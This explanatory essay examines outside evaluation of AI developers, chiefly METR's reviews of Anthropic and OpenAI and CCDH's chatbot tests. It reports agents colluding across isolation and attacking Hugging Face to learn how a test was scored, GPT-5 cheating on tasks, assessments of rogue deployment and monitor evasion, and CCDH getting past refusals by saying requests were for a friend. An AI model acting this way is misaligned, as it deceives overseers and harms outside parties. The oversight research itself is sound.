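METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its researchers measure what agents can do, look for signs that they might act in ways nobody intended, and ask whether anyone would notice in time to stop them. This scope is much narrower than a consumer magazine's, and METR would not normally investigate a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice.

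Donations provide nearly all of METR's income. The donors it names include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is roughly twice what Consumer Reports expects to spend on testing in a year, although the donors may pay it out over several years.

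METR also refuses any donation that a frontier developer's employee makes or directs. Such a donation could come with the same expectations as one from the developer itself. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would also raise the cost of METR's other work. With its current funding, METR could probably buy the tokens instead, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

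### Confidential tests before release

METR's earliest evaluation report, from March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. After people mistook METR for an auditor, it described the tests in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to influence whether a company released a model.

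By September 2026, METR had published 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR needed no permission.

The tests also became more thorough. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's written reasoning, partly to check whether the model was deliberately performing below its ability. METR concluded that this was unlikely, but found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything could make METR's measurements misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers raised its confidence in the results. Such a checklist is useful only if the company answers truthfully, and METR had little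 means of checking that.

Some of METR's agreements with developers required it to submit its reports for review and approval, so a company could block a report it disliked. Testing each model just before release also missed the period when the developer was already using it internally. METR warned about this in January 2025, and by November METR (2025) was planning regular assessments of whole companies, which would not depend on a model's release date.

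### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic began writing reports that argued, with evidence, that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, and METR began checking the arguments. The first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public and judge whether it mattered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

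The next two reviews each have two versions because Anthropic revised its reports after METR had seen them. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the 3 March revision.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, as well as other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

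METR still accepted the conclusion, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It expected Anthropic to publish a corrected report. The effect was modest, but Anthropic did improve its safety argument after an outsider found errors in it.

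METR made another objection in May that proved more important later. METR said Anthropic's argument was about AI fully automating research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before replacing researchers.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first assessment of several companies together ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and its unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

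METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means (what harm the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

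METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Each company could also protect itself by withdrawing before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

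Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed some supporting details without a note. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment. It seldom contested redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

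METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In return for the four companies' cooperation, it gave up much of the kind of pressure that crash-test ratings put on car manufacturers. It described the exercise as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability, but stood by its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR had already sent individual staff members to developers for short visits. In early 2026, one of them spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

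On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a longer arrangement, under which METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company had recently signed the White House accord, in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what falls into each category.

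Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement seem more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also sets out what the company thinks good outside evaluation needs. Evaluators should have the expertise to test frontier models and to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer. Anthropic argues that they also need deep access, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and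 give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Developers also need to trust evaluators with their secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Unlike METR, Accenture is paid for its work, and calling both embedded evaluators hides this difference.

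Anthropic has also had early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told a conference on the day of the announcement that access was not enough. She said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Testing a model alone can also be misleading, because the software around an agent may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

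### How METR's terms have changed

The acceleration assessment, one of METR's main arrangements with developers, was an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published it on 5 November 2026.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Unreleased models, later with answers to questions | Short | Company reviewed the text | Company approved some reports |
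| Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | One month | Any non-public information | No company veto, but silent withdrawal possible |
| Acceleration assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Any non-public information | No veto over conclusions |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk staff | From autumn 2026 | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | No veto over findings |

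The last two arrangements overlapped. The acceleration assessment began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. The earlier start may explain why Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, although its announcement of the team described a narrower right to redact.

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR has been strongest on independence. It took no payment for any of this work and, in the acceleration assessment, kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

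METR's access has improved greatly but still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the acceleration assessment, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so outsiders still have no independent figure for how much of its computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

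Transparency has been the weakest point. The earliest tests fell short because METR had no right to disclose what it found. The Frontier Risk Report was better, but silent withdrawals and unmarked redactions could still mislead readers. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This was an improvement because readers could see how far they had to take METR's word. The Forum's later letter on embedded evaluators calls for full editorial control, which METR did not quite have, since it could write any conclusion but could not publish all the evidence for it.

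### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

AI models now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. If each model helps build a better successor sooner, progress could accelerate until people can no longer supervise it properly. Developers call this recursive self-improvement. Outsiders who see only released models may notice this acceleration late.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this was uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment until 29 October.

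The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result also depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The best models now answer so many benchmark questions correctly that the scores are less useful for measuring further progress, and doing well on neatly defined tasks may not mean doing well at messier work.

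METR's access made a clear difference to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once internal models are included. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the others.

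METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers saw "signs of life" that this might change soon.

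The estimate surprised some of METR's own staff. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected to find. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier. Part of METR's contribution was to use internal data to test a claim Anthropic had made about itself.

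### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In August 2026 the company published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. METR compared the public report with a private version and published its review on the same day as the acceleration assessment.

Anthropic had written publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the company's best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the main measures in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would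 have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording made an uncertain, borderline judgment look clear-cut, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. The wording was not false, and Anthropic had some reason to choose it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. After reading the review alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

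These judgments are compatible. An early warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low. But the threshold is of little use if the company alone decides whether it has been crossed. METR could publish its disagreement, but it had no power to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

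The redaction of the evidence on bottlenecks is particularly serious, because a doubled rate of progress is much less alarming if a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, will soon slow it down. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot examine the analysis behind that finding. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

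Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, especially from a company that wants the industry to slow down, because a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs. But the information is also commercially valuable, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or Anthropic's business.

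Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about this. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. But she refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

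White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier" and had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Someone would have to measure the speed to enforce any such limit, and if the measurements stayed secret, legislators would have to trust the company and its evaluator about whether the company had exceeded it.

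Mowshowitz is fairly relaxed about the redactions if the report could not have been released without them, but he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to let a second evaluator, such as a state institute with secure facilities, examine the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. Consumer Reports' mistake with the infant car seats came to light within two weeks because a public agency could repeat the crash test, but no public body can currently repeat METR's analysis.

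### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident had an outside victim, so OpenAI could not keep it entirely private, as it could have done with a worrying result in an internal test. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

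That finding matters because the remedy depends on the motive. If the agents were seeking only the answers, OpenAI might have solved the problem by storing the answers more securely. But agents willing to attack another company to learn how they are being marked could do so in many other tests. The evidence for this motive is less certain than the evidence for what the agents did, because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

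Incident investigations also differ from METR's other work because they start from a known event. In late July METR had published a guide to such investigations, covering the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share what they find. The investigation's findings also reached lawmakers, who have more power than METR. A House committee met representatives of METR, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic in mid-September, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

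California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's findings could support part of that case, particularly the evidence that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together. But California has to show what OpenAI should have foreseen, and METR concentrated on what the agents did and why. The lawsuit came about three months after METR's report, but the break-in was already public, so the timing does not show that the report led to the lawsuit.

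The suit could nevertheless produce evidence that OpenAI was legally free to withhold from METR. In an American civil case, the state can ask a court to order a company to hand over documents, and can question its staff under oath.

### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), two months before the November assessments, that METR cannot provide a meaningful check. The essay cites social ties between the two organisations, METR's small staff, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access.

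METR's own disclosures include an example of the social ties between evaluators and developers. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but in a field this small, many evaluators could reasonably expect to work for a developer one day, and may be reluctant to make enemies there. Neither such a review nor refusing the company's money removes that incentive.

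But METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic could not have welcomed. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, caught the miscounted survey answer, suggested that the company had passed its own warning threshold, and told readers about the abandoned check on computing power. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left these out.

The objection about staff is correct for now. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, and they also have other developers to assess. Two and a half people can examine the data Anthropic gives them and interview 15 of its employees, but they are unlikely to discover something the company is determined to hide. Even with laboratories and legal powers, two government agencies took more than a year to get the truth from Volkswagen. METR can use its new funding to hire more people, though such experts are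 scarce.

Anthropic's power to end METR's access is harder to overcome. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic would probably not expel METR after one harsh report, since it has publicly promised to host independent evaluators and would look bad if it broke that promise. It could more easily decline a few extra requests or interpret its redaction categories more broadly. METR would then have to decide each time whether the issue was worth a public dispute.

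Cotra has argued for publishing evidence so that others can judge the evaluators as well as the developers. This answers much of Gyges's criticism, because readers who can check METR's reasoning don't need to know who its staff are friends with. For example, METR published the range of estimates from its benchmark analysis in the November assessment, along with the choices that produced them, so a sceptic can argue for 1.4 instead of 1.9.

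But Cotra's remedy is weakest where the public most needs it, because METR relied most heavily on evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish. For that part of the assessment, readers have to depend on METR's reputation and independence, which Gyges questions. Publishing more would help, but some of the evidence may be dangerous to release.

A government could guarantee evaluators' access, so that a developer could not withdraw it after a critical report. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

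## Uninvited tests of chatbots and the legal risks testers face

Anthropic can end METR's access to its internal models, but anyone can open an ordinary chatbot account. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, tests chatbots through such accounts, as does the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. Their researchers hide who they are, like Consumer Reports' secret shoppers. But the shoppers own what they buy, whereas a chatbot runs on its developer's computers under terms the developer wrote.

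### Three invented teenagers

In the summer of 2025, CCDH researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one wanted to lose weight and one hoped to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers spent up to two hours on each account, asking 20 prepared questions and accepting some of the chatbot's offers of further help. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation.

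The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 test questions.

The researchers then sent each question 20 times through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if they included a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

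CCDH published all 60 questions, the model version and the main setting, so anyone could repeat the test. But the 53% depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Some asked for help with suicide, while others asked whether steroids make people taller or which foods relieve stress. Only one question gave a child's age, although several mentioned school or parents. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often real teenagers get dangerous advice. CCDH's summary also wrongly describes it as the share of prompts that produced harmful answers. In the API test, 36 of the 60 prompts (60%) produced at least one harmful answer.

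The researchers had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train its models on a user's conversations, but this protected the test only until CCDH published the questions.

### OpenAI's objections and its new safeguards

OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people with thoughts of self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust. PBS reported that the chatbot had also often given the invented teenagers useful information, such as a crisis hotline.

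CCDH tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, that autumn. According to Futurism, GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 63 of 120 cases, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the upgrade generated even more potential harm. The evidence for his claim is weak, because a gap of 11 answers could easily be due to chance if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The results better support the weaker claim that GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o in this test.

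OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. In the first study, however, the API gave harmful answers to fewer of the questions than the app did, even with 20 attempts at each. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers using the app had longer conversations and pushed back against refusals. OpenAI's objection was stronger by October, because ChatGPT had gained parental controls and begun automatically moving some conversations to safer models. An API test could not measure either change. CCDH could have answered the objection by repeating its conversations in the app.

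OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measurements, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI said it had announced this work when it launched GPT-5 in August, the same week that CCDH published its first report. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company announced its parental controls the following week. CCDH probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the lawsuit is a likelier reason for the parental controls.

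### Ten chatbots and plans for violence

In December 2025, CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios involving violence, such as school shootings and assassinations. The researchers again posed as 13-year-olds. On average, the chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged the user in only 12%. ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

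Claude's result made it hard for competitors to argue that no chatbot could pass the test, just as the Volvo S40's four stars made it hard for carmakers to argue that Euro NCAP's standard was unattainable.

The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports how the companies responded. OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" but said it had since improved how its model detects and refuses violent requests. Google said the model in the test no longer powered its Gemini chatbot. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Gizmodo said the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour.

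Google's objection points to a real weakness, because months can pass between a test and its publication. But a newer model is not necessarily safer. Outsiders could check all three companies' claims by repeating the test on their current products, preferably with new scenarios.

### Counting the images Grok made

CCDH could study Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, without inventing users. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok to undress others in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on X. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.

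The New York Times (2026) separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images. It counted only images of women and called its estimate conservative, so its result is compatible with CCDH's. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, and software or a person had to guess each subject's age. AFP adds that CCDH did not say how many of the people shown had consented.

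X acted before CCDH published its report on 22 January. According to Newswav, it restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people five days later. Governments had also begun investigations, so CCDH cannot take credit for these changes. CCDH did check part of X's response, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

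This kind of study avoids the main objection to tests that use invented teenagers, because it measures what a product did for real users. It works only when the results are public, but most chatbot conversations are private.

### Common Sense Media's risk ratings

Common Sense Media gives each product an overall risk rating, the worst of which is "unacceptable". According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the organisation combines industry benchmarks with questions like those young people ask. Its researchers play teenagers who are curious, vulnerable or provocative, and judge the product against eight principles that express the organisation's values. Someone with different values could therefore rate the same answers differently.

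In 2025, it worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to assess ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support. Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that the testers used teenage accounts to send thousands of messages that suggested distress or a crisis. They used the companies' protections for teenagers where available, so the companies could not say that the testers had bypassed them.

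The chatbots often gave suitable, scripted answers to clear questions in short exchanges. In longer conversations, according to Common Sense Media (2025), they missed warning signs and their safeguards weakened. This finding is more credible because OpenAI had acknowledged in August of that year that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The testers credited the companies for their work on suicide prevention but found failures across other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis. They concluded that teenagers should not use any of the four chatbots for mental health support.

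A parent can act on that advice immediately. But an overall rating is harder for an outsider to reproduce than CCDH's count of harmful answers, and the rating may not change when a product gets slightly better or worse.

Common Sense Media also tested Grok through its app, website and X account. It found unacceptable risks for under-18s in every mode it tried, including Kids Mode.

### Working with OpenAI while rating it

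Common Sense Media describes its assessments as independent, but it has also partnered with OpenAI, one of the companies it assesses. In January 2024 it announced that the two would write guidance on AI for families and schools and select versions of ChatGPT suitable for them.

In late 2025, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. In January 2026, they merged these into a single proposal that included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign.

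The organisation's founder, James Steyer, argued that working together was better than confusing voters with two competing measures. OpenAI presented the deal as a way to get strong protections for teenagers. Other child-safety campaigners objected that OpenAI had helped write its own rules, and that the measure would make it too hard for families to hold companies liable. Both accounts may be right, since a compromise can be more likely to pass because the company it affects most has removed what it disliked most.

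The partnership does not appear to have led Common Sense Media to rate OpenAI's products favourably. While it was in place, Common Sense Media found that OpenAI's video app, Sora, posed unacceptable risks and recommended that teenagers not use it. The mental health assessment also criticised ChatGPT, although it criticised the three competitors too.

But a few harsh verdicts don't rule out subtler influence. An organisation that needs a company's money for a campaign might delay a critical report until after the vote, or test a competitor first. METR avoids this conflict by refusing developers' money. Common Sense Media could reduce it by publishing its testing schedule in advance and having people outside the campaign approve the ratings.

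### What terms of service and the law prohibit

OpenAI's terms prohibit users from bypassing its safety measures and automatically extracting output from its services. A researcher who gets around a refusal by claiming that a question is for a presentation is arguably breaking the first rule. Registering under a false age may cause further problems. A company could sue for breach of contract, but closing the account is much easier.

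Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed in late 2023 that its software could produce near-copies of film stills. He opened another account to continue, and the company banned that one too. The bans did not suppress his results, but a tester who keeps losing accounts can't easily check whether a company has fixed a problem.

American law on computer access is a more serious threat because it carries criminal penalties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access the owner allowed. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, holding that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put information off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people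 for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent companies from suing.

Copyright law can also apply, because it prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, though there is an exemption for security research. In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office for a similar exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the office refused. It thought the main obstacles were account bans and companies' terms, which an exemption would not remove.

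These protections mostly cover security flaws, such as a way to steal another user's data. A chatbot that gives a child a dangerous diet is faulty, but the fault may not count as a security flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, wanted laws to explicitly cover testing for bias, toxicity and other harmful output. He also said that real examples of research abandoned because of legal risk would help make the case.

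### X's lawsuit against CCDH

X sued CCDH in July 2023 over its research on hate speech and disinformation on the platform. X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, breaking the terms of service by scraping (automatically collecting) posts, and improperly using someone else's login to a commercial database. The company sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

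X sued CCDH for breach of contract rather than defamation, which would have required X to show that CCDH had published something false. A contract claim depends only on how the researchers got their data, so even an accurate report can lead to one. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, joined other groups in arguing that companies should not be able to use such claims to punish criticism.

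A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against the non-profit CCDH in March 2024. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as quoted in Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. He also held that X could not use a contract claim to recover advertising revenue it had lost because of what CCDH published. X appealed, and the appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

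The judgment helps AI evaluators, but it does not permit them to break terms of service. A developer that sued for a smaller loss, such as the cost of investigating a tester's automated requests, might do better. X has since changed its terms to charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day beyond the permitted limit, so it may no longer need to prove a loss.

Defending such a case can ruin a group financially even if it wins. Media Matters, another nonprofit that X has sued, says it has spent millions of dollars on its defence. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing lawsuits against the group in Ireland and Singapore. A nonprofit protected by American free speech law may therefore have to defend the same research in countries with weaker protections.

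### The attempt to deport CCDH's chief executive

In December 2025, the US government imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans, accusing them of working to censor speech or burden American technology companies with regulation. Ahmed is British but lives in Washington as a permanent resident, so he does not need a visa. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government could deport all five because their presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. Ahmed told PBS that the accusation was confusing and that a nonprofit has no power to censor anyone.

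On 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his lawsuit on 8 September 2026. She thought he might well have valid claims, but a recent appeal ruling meant her court had no jurisdiction over them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the ban on detaining him for five more business days so that he could appeal.

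A separate case has gone better for researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes a challenge to the wider policy of deporting foreigners who study online platforms or denying them visas. A court in Washington suspended the policy on 14 July 2026, and in November it agreed with the researchers that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph. The institute says fear of the policy had already led some researchers to reduce their work or stop speaking publicly.

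The government objected to Ahmed's work on social media, not his tests of chatbots. But his organisation does both, and its other staff could reasonably worry that criticising a large American AI company would attract similar attention. Critics could feel this pressure even if the developer never asked the government to act.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The nonprofits included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and The Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop the company from becoming a more conventional business.

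Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said Musk did not fund Encode. The Midas Project said OpenAI had demanded information about all of the group's funders.

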